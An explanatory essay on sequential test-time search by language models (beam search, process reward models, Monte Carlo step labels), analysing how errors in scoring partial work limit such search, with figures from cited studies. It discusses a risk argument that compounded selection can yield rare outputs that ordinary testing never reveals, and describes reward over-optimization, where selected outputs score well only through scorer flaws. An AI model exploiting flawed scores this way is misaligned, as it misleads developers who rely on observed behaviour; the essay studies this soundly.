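# Judging unfinished work: how errors in scoring partial solutions limit sequential search by AI models

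## What is sequential search, and how does it differ from picking the best of many?

Sequential search is a way to improve a language model's output without retraining it. The model proposes several possible next steps, a scoring method ranks them, and the model continues from the best ones. It can build a proof, program or plan this way over many rounds. A simpler alternative, picking the best of many, lets the model finish many separate attempts and scores them only at the end. Both methods use extra computation when the model is in use, which researchers call test-time compute. But sequential search requires scoring incomplete work at every round, while picking the best of many only requires scoring finished work.

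The difference matters for an argument about AI risk. If repeated selection can push a model far beyond the behaviour its developers have observed, a model that looks harmless in ordinary use may become harmful when used in a search. But long searches will mostly waste computation if the intermediate scores are too unreliable to guide the selection.

### Picking the best of many

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and it writes a response by drawing one token (a word or fragment of a word) after another. This distribution over responses, before any search or selection, is the model's base policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n complete responses from the base policy, gives each an outcome score (a score for finished work) and returns the one with the highest score. The scores often come from a reward model, which maps a prompt and a response to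 a number. That number may represent human preference or, in mathematics and coding, correctness (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$*, 2026).

Extra samples bring diminishing returns and sometimes lower performance. A reward model has flaws, and a large enough sample will contain outputs that score well only because of them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe this failure, called over-optimization, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*

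Repeated sampling is the same procedure without the selection. A model makes many independent, complete attempts at a problem, and researchers check whether any is right. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. Unit tests could confirm a correct repair, so higher coverage meant more problems solved.

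Without such a checker, most of the gain disappeared. On a benchmark of math word problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. So learned scores were already unreliable for finished answers, before being used to rate partial ones.

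### One puzzle, solved both ways

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each exactly once, to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the game to test sequential search on GPT-4, then the leading model. One example in the paper uses the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, and a solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

Under best-of-n, the model writes n complete solutions, each with three equations. One attempt might begin with 4 + 9 = 13. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't be combined to make 24, so the attempt has already failed, but the model still writes two more equations. Another might run 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Scoring the outcome is easy because it only requires checking that the result is 24 and that each starting number is used once. But the other attempts can't build on a good first equation, and an attempt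 that starts well but goes wrong in its second equation scores the same as one that started badly.

Step-level beam search uses the good first line. The model reads the four numbers and proposes several first equations, perhaps these:

- 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9 and 13
- 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13

A separate prompt then asked the same model to rate whether each set of remaining numbers could reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Yao and colleagues sampled every rating three times. The search kept the five best candidates and had the model propose a second equation for each. From 4, 4 and 10, for example, the model might propose 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8 and 10, which cannot make 24, or 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. The search rated and pruned these results in the same way, then repeated the process for the third equation.

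Each set of leftover numbers, together with the equations that produced it, is a partial solution. The one with 4, 4 and 10 is viable, meaning that it can still lead to a correct answer. If the model had rated it "impossible", the search might have discarded it, which would be a false prune. This kind of beam search never returns to a partial solution it has discarded.

On 100 fairly hard games, a single written-out attempt succeeded 4% of the time. Beam search succeeded in 45% of games when it kept one candidate per round and in 74% when it kept five. Best-of-100 succeeded in 49%, but that figure assumes a perfect checker choosing among the attempts, while beam search relied on GPT-4's own ratings. Complete attempts often failed because of an early mistake, and about 60% had already failed after the first equation. However, partial solutions are relatively easy to score in this game, because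 a solution has only three steps and only two small numbers remain by the last round.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the same general recipe to longer problems, from competition mathematics. The search samples N first steps, keeps the top N/M by score, and samples M continuations of each, which brings the number of candidates back to N. With N = 16 and M = 4, for instance, four candidates survive each round and each gets four continuations. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed, and a last round of scoring picks the final answer.

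### What a step score estimates

Snell and colleagues replaced the prompt that rates leftovers with a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score the individual steps of a solution. Ideally, this score would equal the value of the partial solution, meaning the chance that it leads to success if a specified policy completes it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to any reward, defining the value of a partial response as the average reward it will earn if the base policy writes the rest.

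Snell and colleagues used that definition to make training data without human graders. They had the model finish the solution several times from each step and used the results to estimate how promising the step was. The resulting scores depend on the policy that finished the solutions, just as half a proof may be very useful to a strong mathematician and useless to a weak one. A step score is therefore a prediction about work that hasn't been done yet, which is the underlying reason partial work is hard to judge.

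Monte Carlo tree search, which came from game-playing programs, is another way to use such scores. Where beam search keeps a short list of partial solutions, it keeps a growing tree of them. Each cycle follows a path down the tree, favoring branches with good results so far but sometimes exploring ones it has rarely tried. It adds a new step at the end of the path, estimates where that step leads (by playing the solution out or using a value model), and uses the estimate to update every branch along the path. A branch that scored badly once can be visited again. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the method well suited to reasoning tasks where scores are noisy or arrive only at the end, in their survey of these methods, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*.

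Evolutionary refinement starts with a population of complete drafts, scores them, keeps the best, has the model rewrite or combine those, and repeats. Wei and colleagues describe a similar tree search in which every node is a complete solution and every branch is a rewrite. Because each draft is complete, it can receive an outcome score, which for a program can come from running it. The search is still sequential because each round builds on the drafts kept from the previous one. However, the draft with the highest current score may not be the best one to improve further.

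### How far selection moves a model

Measuring how far each method moves a model from its ordinary behaviour helps compare them as sources of risk. The usual measure is the KL divergence. If p(y) is the probability of an output y under the base policy and q(y) is its probability after selection, the divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the outputs that the selected process produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, a process whose every output is 1,000 times likelier than under the base policy has a divergence of log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

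A policy's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Search cannot leave the support, because selection can only choose among outputs the policy has drawn. A language model typically gives every sequence some tiny probability, so in principle, as Brown and colleagues point out, unlimited sampling would solve every problem. When people describe a strong search as leaving the policy's support, they mean that it reaches outputs the policy would almost never produce by itself. Best-of-n can do this only to a limited extent. It makes an output at most n times as likely, because the output has to appear among the n draws before any scorer can choose it.

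Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that best-of-n's divergence from the base policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which researchers had long used as the exact value. The formula comes from ranking all possible outputs from worst score to best on a scale from 0 to 1, where each output takes up as much room as its probability. An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws tends to land near the top, with density n·v^(n−1) at position v, and the divergence of that density from a uniform one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. But each output covers a stretch of the scale, and shifts within a stretch don't change that output's probability, so the true divergence can be smaller.

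The actual distance from the base policy is sometimes much smaller than the formula gives. Beirami and colleagues describe a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a reward that prefers 1. Selection can at most make the answer 1 certain, which is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the base policy, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. They also found that the formula was too high for a real model. With the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which leaves little room for variety, it was already well above the actual distance at around 20 samples.

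Mudgal and colleagues introduced blockwise best-of-n, in which the model writes n candidates for the next block of text, and the search keeps the one with the highest score and repeats from there. This amounts to a beam search that keeps one candidate. The most important result here is Beirami and colleagues' proof that the method's divergence is at most the single-round bound multiplied by the expected number of blocks. The proof works because the log-probability of a whole output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its blocks, each given what came before. Each round of selection therefore adds its own term to the divergence, and no term can exceed the single-round bound.

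With 16 candidates per round, the bound is log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, for one round and about 18.4 nats for ten. A single round of best-of-n would need about 250 million candidates to have a bound that high. The ten rounds draw 160 blocks, as much text as 16 complete outputs.

| Candidates per round | Bound, one round (nats) | Bound, ten rounds (nats) | Samples for the same bound in a single round |
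|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 12.0 | 460,000 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 18.4 | 250 million |

Numbers of this size occur in experiments. For a dialogue task with blocks of 16 tokens, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives upper bounds of 2.9 nats with two candidates per block and 27.7 nats with sixteen. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to values below 10 nats, reasoning that a policy above that level shows clear signs of overfitting to its reward.

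All of these are upper bounds, and they hold regardless of what the scores mean. The proof for the blockwise case makes no assumption about where the scores come from. If the scorer assigned random scores in every round, the bound after ten rounds would still be 18.4 nats, but the search would produce ordinary samples from the base policy and the true divergence would be zero. A high bound shows that a search could move far from the base policy, but whether it does, and whether the change is useful, depends on the scorer.

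### The dispute

The argument for concern about sequential search starts with how selection compounds over rounds. If an output has ten blocks, and the base policy would write each one time in sixteen, the policy produces the whole output about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, too rarely for any feasible amount of ordinary testing to reveal it. Ten rounds of best-of-16, with a scorer that always recognises the wanted block, produce it far more often. Sixteen draws contain the wanted block about 64% of the time, so all ten rounds succeed about 1.2% of the time, or about once in 80 searches.

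Research on these methods supports the arithmetic. Beirami and colleagues observe that blockwise selection in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete outputs. Mudgal and colleagues found that it could match the reward of ordinary best-of-n with as little as a tenth of the candidates. This is a safety concern if a developer's confidence in a model rests on its usual outputs. Beirami and colleagues suggest that keeping the deployed system close to a reference policy already known to be safe may help preserve safety, but a long search removes much of that assurance.

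The example assumes a scorer that always recognises the right block of unfinished work, which long searches lack. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) relies on a similar assumption. It compares selecting whole sequences with selecting them piece by piece, and piecewise selection does far better as sequences grow longer. But in its model the reward of a sequence is the average of the rewards of its parts, so each part can be scored perfectly in isolation. The paper acknowledges that real language will almost certainly not behave this way. Proofs don't either, since a tidy lemma may turn out to be useless and an awkward detour may be the only way to reach the result.

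Some experimental evidence also supports the reply. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) argues that much work on search has assumed any reasonable score can guide it, and that beam search systematically favours candidates whose scores are too high. In the mathematics experiments of Snell and colleagues, beam search did much better than best-of-n on small budgets but often did worse on large ones. On this view, long searches stall or wander, and real searches make no useful progress over most of the distance that the bounds allow.

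The reply to the optimist is that poor judgement of partial work may be temporary. Snell and colleagues had to train their models specially to verify and revise mathematical work, because even strong commercial models of the time lacked those skills. They expected later models to be better at both, through greater scale and training data aimed at the purpose. They were writing about capability rather than risk, but if they are right, the safety that the optimist sees in bad scores will shrink as models improve. Evidence for this would have to show stronger models getting better at rating unfinished work, not just finished answers, and by enough to keep pace with the longer tasks that people will then give them.

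## Why is unfinished work harder to judge than finished work?

A finished answer is already right or wrong, even if nobody has checked it, while any score for a partial solution is a forecast. Researchers don't all agree on what it should forecast.

### Two definitions of value

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of a partial solution s as V^π(s), the expected success if policy π continues from s. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) instead uses V*(s), the highest score among valid finished solutions that begin with s. When answers are either right or wrong, V*(s) is 1 if s can still lead to a right answer and 0 if it can't. Calculating V* can require searching an enormous number of continuations.

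*$V_0$* (2026) gives an example in which the expected success of a partial solution depends heavily on which model finishes it. The problem is to find the smallest possible value of |z − 1 − i|, rounded to a whole number, for a complex number z such that z − 4/z is purely imaginary. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion both start by correctly deducing that z lies either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2 around the origin. The larger model then correctly places the point 1 + i inside the circle, so the shortest distance runs along a radius and equals 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The smaller model fails to determine whether the point is inside, switches to trigonometry and makes mistakes. The best achievable success rate from their shared opening is 1, but the expected rate is close to 1 if the larger model finishes the solution and close to 0 if the smaller one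 does.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that a policy that picks every next step at random has an expected success of zero only when no continuation can succeed. In principle, then, expected success under such a policy also shows whether a partial solution is viable, but it may be too small to measure. If one continuation in a million succeeds, a researcher would need about a million samples to see one success.

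The value of a partial solution to a search usually lies between the base policy's success rate from that point and the best achievable success rate. Suppose the base policy would correctly complete a partial solution 10% of the time. If the search can try 16 completions and recognise a correct one, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. More completions bring that chance closer to the best achievable. A search with plenty of computation left can therefore give up a good chance of success by discarding a partial solution just because the base policy would usually fail to finish it.

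### Three sources of error

A score for partial work can fail to predict the outcome because the outcome is still undecided, the estimator is imperfect, or the search has produced work unlike the estimator's training data.

Even a judge that correctly scores a partial solution's value at exactly 0.5 can't predict whether a particular attempt will succeed, because the model hasn't written the remaining steps. If the value is v, the best possible forecast has an average squared error of v(1 − v), which is 0.25 when v is 0.5 and zero once the work is finished and v is either 0 or 1. No improvement in the judge can remove this error, but it doesn't change which candidate a search should keep, which is still the one with the higher value. The benefit of that choice is limited, because choosing a candidate with a value of 0.6 over one with a value of 0.5 adds, on average, ten successes per hundred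 attempts.

Imperfect estimators mislead a search. In *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the error of learned judges on grade-school word problems. They approximated the true values by sampling 256 solutions per problem, then compared them with the judges' scores. The typical error (the root mean square) was between 0.24 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for a judge they trained specifically to predict values.

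One of their examples shows how such errors cause a false prune. Jon finishes a triathlon in 170 minutes and beats James by 10 minutes, so James took 180. A judge trained on final outcomes gave the correct step, 170 + 10 = 180, scores of 0.175 and 0.160 in two candidate solutions. It gave the incorrect step, 170 − 10 = 160, scores of 0.914 and 0.906. A PRM also scored the incorrect step higher (0.710 and 0.661) than the correct one (0.657 and 0.648), but by a smaller margin. With either judge, beam search kept the incorrect step and got the wrong answer. These scoring errors occurred on simple arithmetic only a few lines from the end of the solution, and learned step scores tend to be less accurate further from the end.

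A learned judge also makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs. It usually trains on work that a model produced by ordinary sampling, but after several rounds of selection, a search may ask it to score work that the base policy would almost never write. Drift from the base policy, already a concern with sequential search, therefore also takes the search away from the judge's training data. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in an experiment on correcting mistakes. As training went on, a model became better at fixing errors in solutions like those in its training data, but worse at fixing errors in the solutions it was now writing itself.

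### How researchers label steps

To train a PRM, researchers need many partial solutions with a label on each step. Human annotators can mark each step as right or wrong, as they did for PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled mathematics solutions. But human labelling is slow and expensive, and hard problems need expert annotators.

The cheaper method, which Snell and colleagues used, is Monte Carlo completion. A model writes k independent continuations from the step being scored, a program compares each final answer with the known correct one, and the share that match is the estimate of the step's value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step and tried two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, while a hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds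 and 0 otherwise.

With so few continuations, chance has a large effect. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of the estimate is the square root of v(1 − v)/k. For a true value of 0.1 and k = 8, the standard error is about 0.11, which is larger than the value itself. There is also a 43% chance (0.9^8) that all eight continuations fail, in which case the hard label marks a viable step as wrong. Zhang and colleagues also removed every step after the first one labelled wrong, so a single mislabelled step could discard the rest of a good solution.

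| True value | Standard error, 8 continuations | Chance that all 8 fail | Standard error, 128 continuations | Chance that all 128 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 0.04 | almost zero |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 43% | 0.03 | almost zero |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 85% | 0.01 | 7.5% |

Errors of this size can reverse a comparison. If one step has a true value of 0.1 and another 0.3, and each is scored from eight continuations, the worse step will score at least as high as the better one about 24% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. Scoring every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations at eight per step and 1,280 at 128 per step.

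*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that labels based on one or two successes are also unreliable, because many steps labeled this way have a low true chance of success. However, when Zhang and colleagues required more successes before counting a step as correct, the resulting PRMs got worse, probably because the stricter rule also rejects many correct steps that the completing model was too weak to build on.

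### Correct steps and useful steps

Sampling more continuations reduces the chance error in Monte Carlo labels, but other errors remain. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones on PRM800K, using seven different models to write the continuations. The two sets of labels agreed only 61% to 67% of the time, and neither more samples nor stronger models eliminated the disagreement.

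The remaining disagreement arises because the two methods measure different things. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a step's correctness, which is fixed once the step is written, and its potential to lead to a right answer, which depends on what the model does next. Human annotators mark correctness, while Monte Carlo completion estimates potential. A correct step therefore gets a low estimate if the model usually makes a mistake later, and a flawed step gets a high one if the model usually corrects it.

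*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with human judgements of where each solution first went wrong, and found both patterns. On questions the completing model rarely solved, its labels tended to place the first error too early, because the model failed even from correct steps. A stronger model more often placed the error too late, mainly on questions it usually solved, because it could recover from the original mistake.

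A correct step can also be useless. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a step that merely restates the question. A strong solver would succeed with or without it, so the partial solution still scores highly and the step seems to deserve credit. In another of their examples, beam search keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 5 percentage points and discards one that raised it by 20, because the first started from a more promising position. They suggest scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success. This only helps if the model that writes the continuations is neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong model succeeds from almost any position and a very weak one from almost none, so good and bad steps would get similar scores.

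The opposite case, a vital step that looks useless, may be the hardest for any judge. Xiang and colleagues discuss the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line rotates about one point in a set until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and this repeats forever. Contestants had to show that some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes only a few sentences and begins by choosing a line with about half the points on each side. That choice doesn't look helpful until the solver has worked out how the line moves. Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem, while many others tried standard tools that didn't work. A judge that saw only the first step of each attempt would have good reason to prefer the standard tools.

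The best kind of label therefore depends on its purpose. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from Monte Carlo completion, from a prompted language model and from human annotators, then tested them on two tasks. One was to find the first wrong step in a solution, scored by F1, which is high only if the PRM both locates errors and doesn't flag errors in correct solutions. The other was to choose the best of eight finished solutions.

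| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Finding errors, easy problems (F1) | Finding errors, hard problems (F1) | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo completion | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Prompted language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best results on hard problems with less than a third of the data, while the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did well on easy problems but very poorly on hard ones. This weakness matters for search, which is most useful on problems that a model can't already solve. For choosing among finished solutions, the order was reversed, but the differences were small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three PRMs, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by training only on solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the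 prompted model agreed on where the error was, which meant discarding about 60% of the data.

### An agent's confidence before and after it finishes

Mathematics solutions are short compared with the work of AI agents, which may take dozens of actions before they give an answer. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's uncertainty could be used to predict early on that it would fail. The study used five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and 646 questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart contain questions about facts that are hard to find online, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions. The agents could search the web and read pages, using up to 80 tool calls, and each model attempted every question eight times.

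At each step, the agent stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also calculated four signals from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, since an uncertain model tends to spread probability over more options.

The signals were measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC of stated confidence is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed run, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the runs are ranked, so an agent that is always overconfident can still have a high AUROC.

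Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at completion. No signal averaged more than 0.60 at the halfway point, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Combining the signals didn't help. Halfway through, the agents were on average 77% confident, though well under half of their runs succeeded. Of the runs with confidence below 80% at that point, 68% failed, only slightly more than the average failure rate of 62%.

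Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' frequent changes of direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It tried one clue, then another, then both together, and its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over four searches. The combined search led it to Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 95. Its earlier scores were for approaches it was about to abandon. Such changes appeared in 87% of BrowseComp runs, at an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence had almost no correlation with success just before an agent's last change of direction, but a moderate one (0.3 to 0.5) five steps after it.

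This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the steps after the last change of direction are also closest to the end. Coding tasks provide better support, since early actions alter files and so constrain later ones. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, and the AUROC of their confidence at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78.

The result is weaker evidence about sequential search than the headline numbers suggest. The signals are the agents' own expressions of uncertainty, and a separate model trained to predict an agent's success might do better. In the main prompt, Li and colleagues also asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. They tried two other wordings, about whether the current path would lead to the right answer, and saw the same pattern, but only for one model on two benchmarks.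 Even those wordings left out the chance that the agent would find a better path, which is part of the value of its work so far. On the other hand, the AUROC pools runs on different questions, so some of it may come from telling easy questions from hard ones, which wouldn't help a search choose between candidates for the same question.

Poor judgement, rather than an undecided outcome, caused some of the weakness in predictions at the halfway point. Li and colleagues had a second model watch one agent's BrowseComp runs for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, the second model predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. We don't know how much better a judge could do. To find out, researchers would have to resume each run many times from its midpoint and count the successes, as in Monte Carlo labelling.

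Li and colleagues also compared two ways for an agent to act on its confidence. It could stop to reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during a run, or finish the run and start again if its final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, starting again gave more accurate answers on all three benchmarks with both models they tested. This gives some support to the optimist's view that computation is better used on complete attempts than on steering partial ones, at least when an agent has to judge its own work.

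### Finished work that is also hard to judge

Finished work isn't always easy to judge. A long proof may have a mistake on any page, and it may take years to learn whether a policy plan was good. Even when a mathematics problem has a known answer, a solution can reach it through faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened more often on harder problems, and that most of the process reward models (PRMs) available at the time detected fewer than half of these cases. Xiang and colleagues write that Monte Carlo labelling can't be used for proofs or scientific derivations, because they have no final answer to compare.

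The proof and the plan are hard to judge for different reasons. The proof's text determines whether it is correct, so the only difficulty is checking it, which closer reading or proof-checking software can overcome. The plan's success depends on what people do after they adopt it, so by the definitions above it is still a partial solution, even if the document looks complete.

For an ideal judge, finished work is never harder to assess than unfinished work, because the judge could always ignore the extra text. Suppose a partial solution has a value of 0.5, and the next step will move it to either 0.9 or 0.1. Seeing that step reduces the average squared error of the judge's forecast from 0.25 to 0.09. Real judges don't always benefit from seeing more. For example, a model may easily follow the first lemma of a proof but no longer understand the argument by page 50.

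The gap in difficulty between judging finished and unfinished work is therefore widest where there is an easy, reliable test for finished work. In programming, for example, unit tests can check a complete program but usually can't run on a fragment. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains that, as a result, developers of PRMs for code have had to use noisy Monte Carlo estimates for partial programs. Where no such test exists, the gap is narrower, but only because scores for finished work are also poor. This doesn't help sequential search, because Monte Carlo labels for partial work depend on reliable verdicts about finished work.

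## How do judging errors add up over many steps?

A search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidate favours good candidates, but also those whose scores happen to be too high. The largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, worked out how such errors affect a PRM-guided search, first at one step and then over a whole solution.

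### One step

Joo and Klabjan treat the score of a partial solution as its true value plus two errors. One is a fixed bias, which recurs whenever the judge sees the same feature. The other is random noise, drawn anew from a normal distribution for every candidate.

Take the noise alone. Suppose that one candidate is viable and that its true value exceeds each rival's by two standard deviations of the noise. That describes a fairly good judge, since the viable candidate would outscore a single rival 92% of the time. Against n rivals, it gets the top score with probability

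∫ φ(z) Φ(z + 2)^n dz,

where z is the error in the viable candidate's own score, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A non-viable candidate therefore wins about 18% of the time when there are 3 of them and about 41% of the time when there are 15. The highest of 3 random errors is 0.85 standard deviations on average. The highest of 15 is 1.74, which nearly closes the gap.

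Joo and Klabjan's first theorem gives a minimum for this failure rate, for any number of viable candidates. They choose a cutoff and calculate the chance that every viable candidate's noise falls below it while at least one non-viable candidate's noise exceeds the cutoff by more than the gap in true value. A non-viable candidate must win whenever this happens. It can also win in other ways, so the minimum may be well below the real rate. In the example with 15 rivals, the minimum is about 20%.

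In those figures, the number of viable candidates is always one, but a search that draws more candidates usually draws more viable ones too. In the last two columns of this table, each candidate instead has a 5% chance of being viable, and viable candidates have the same advantage of two standard deviations.

| Candidates | Wrong choice, if exactly one is viable | No viable candidate, at 5% each | Total failure rate, at 5% each |
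|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 81% | 85% |
| 16 | 41% | 44% | 62% |
| 64 | 62% | 4% | 32% |

Sampling 64 candidates instead of 4 lowers the failure rate here. With 4 candidates, almost every failure happens because none of them is viable, while with 64, almost every failure happens because the judge scores a wrong candidate above a viable one.

The total keeps falling because, with normal noise, a higher score is always stronger evidence that a candidate is viable. This can stop being true when the judge has a fixed bias. If the judge badly overrates one rare kind of wrong step, a larger sample is more likely to contain it, and the search will then choose it. Joo and Klabjan warn that drawing more candidates may not cure over-optimization, and their warning applies most to errors of this kind.

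### Thirty steps

The simplest search is greedy, meaning that it keeps one candidate per step. If that candidate isn't viable, no later step can lead to a correct answer. The search therefore succeeds only if it makes a viable choice at every step, and the chance of that is the product of the survival rates at each step. With a 95% survival rate per step, the chance is about 21% (0.95^30) over 30 steps and about 0.6% over 100.

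Joo and Klabjan prove a general form of this result. If a search that has survived so far has at least a certain chance of failing at each step, its chance of surviving every step is at most the product of one minus each of those minimum chances. Failure here includes drawing no viable candidate as well as choosing the wrong one. To keep a 50% chance of success, a search can have a failure rate of at most 2.3% per step over 30 steps, and about a tenth of that, 0.23%, over 300.

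This is the most precise form of the optimist's argument, but a low survival rate doesn't by itself make a search ineffective. In the earlier example of a ten-block output, a perfect scorer raised the success rate from the base policy's one in about 1.1 trillion attempts to about one in 80 searches. With the noise described above, the rate is about one in 3,200 searches, still roughly 350 million times the base policy's. Noise of this size would do little to reassure someone worried about rare, harmful outputs.

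Sequential search looks much worse when each step is easy. Suppose the base policy has a 95% chance of staying viable at each of 30 steps. One attempt succeeds 21% of the time, and 16 separate attempts include at least one success 98% of the time. A greedy search with 16 candidates per step generates about as much text, but its chance of failing at each step would have to be below 0.1% to match that 98%. It needs such a low failure rate because it keeps only one path, while separate attempts can fail in different places.

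The comparison reverses on harder steps. If the base policy has only a 70% chance of staying viable at each step, the chance that 16 attempts include a success is about 1 in 2,800, while a search with a 5% chance of failing at each step still succeeds 21% of the time. Both comparisons assume that a reliable checker picks out the successful attempt at the end.

### What the calculation assumes

A search is less likely to discard a viable candidate if it keeps more than one candidate. In the example with one viable candidate and 15 rivals, a search that keeps the top four loses the viable one only if at least four rivals outscore it. That happens about 11% of the time, compared with 41% for a greedy search. Joo and Klabjan extend their theorem to this case and conclude that keeping more candidates reduces the problem but does not remove it.

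Whether the errors are independent matters as much. A judge that overrates every candidate by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, so errors shared by all candidates do no harm. If three-quarters of the noise variance were common to all the candidates, the failure rate against 15 rivals would fall from 41% to about 2.5%. But errors that only some candidates share can be worse than independent ones. When several candidates contain the same attractive mistake, the judge may overrate all of them and fill the beam with them. Keeping four candidates then gives little more protection than keeping one. Joo and Klabjan handle such errors separately, with a selection rule that favours dissimilar candidates.

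They also assume that the noise stays the same or shrinks as the solution progresses, because the outcome becomes clearer near the end. Halving the noise removes three-quarters of its variance, so a late choice can be far safer than an early one. If the losses shrink fast enough, survival levels off instead of falling towards zero. Survival declines exponentially only if the loss per step stays above some minimum. Long tasks may well meet that condition, since most of their steps are far from the end, and the agents that Li and colleagues studied gave only weak signals of success even 90% of the way through.

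The average error rate per step can't predict how many searches survive unless researchers also know how the errors cluster. Suppose a judge loses 10% of searches per step on half of all problems and none on the other half. The average loss is 5%, but about 52% of searches survive 30 steps, compared with 21% if the loss were 5% on every problem. Fixed bias could easily produce this pattern, because a judge that scores one technique wrongly fails repeatedly on problems that need it and does well on others.

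Joo and Klabjan tested how a real search responds to noise by adding a fresh random amount to every PRM score. They used the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered the accuracy of an ordinary beam search by 12.7% of its value without added noise. Tripling the noise increased the loss only to 16.9%.

Useless scores turn the search into ordinary sampling, and this model could solve 70% of the full benchmark without any search, so the search didn't collapse. Ordinary sampling would not prevent a collapse on problems that the model almost never solves. The test also measured only the effect of added noise, since the PRM's existing biases were present throughout.

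### Discarding good work and continuing bad work

The opposite of a false prune is a false continuation, in which the judge accepts a dead end. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from each error.

Their main test problem was 3-SAT, in which a solver must assign true or false to a set of variables so that every one of many short conditions holds. The solver sets one variable at a time, works out what follows, and returns to an earlier choice when it meets a contradiction. Phua and colleagues gave it an exact program that recognised every dead end in advance, then reversed some of that program's verdicts at random. On problems with 50 variables, they obtained these results:

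| Share of verdicts reversed | Solved, with false prunes | Predicted survival of one solution path | Solved, with false continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 36% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 56% | 1% | 100% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | almost zero | 100% |

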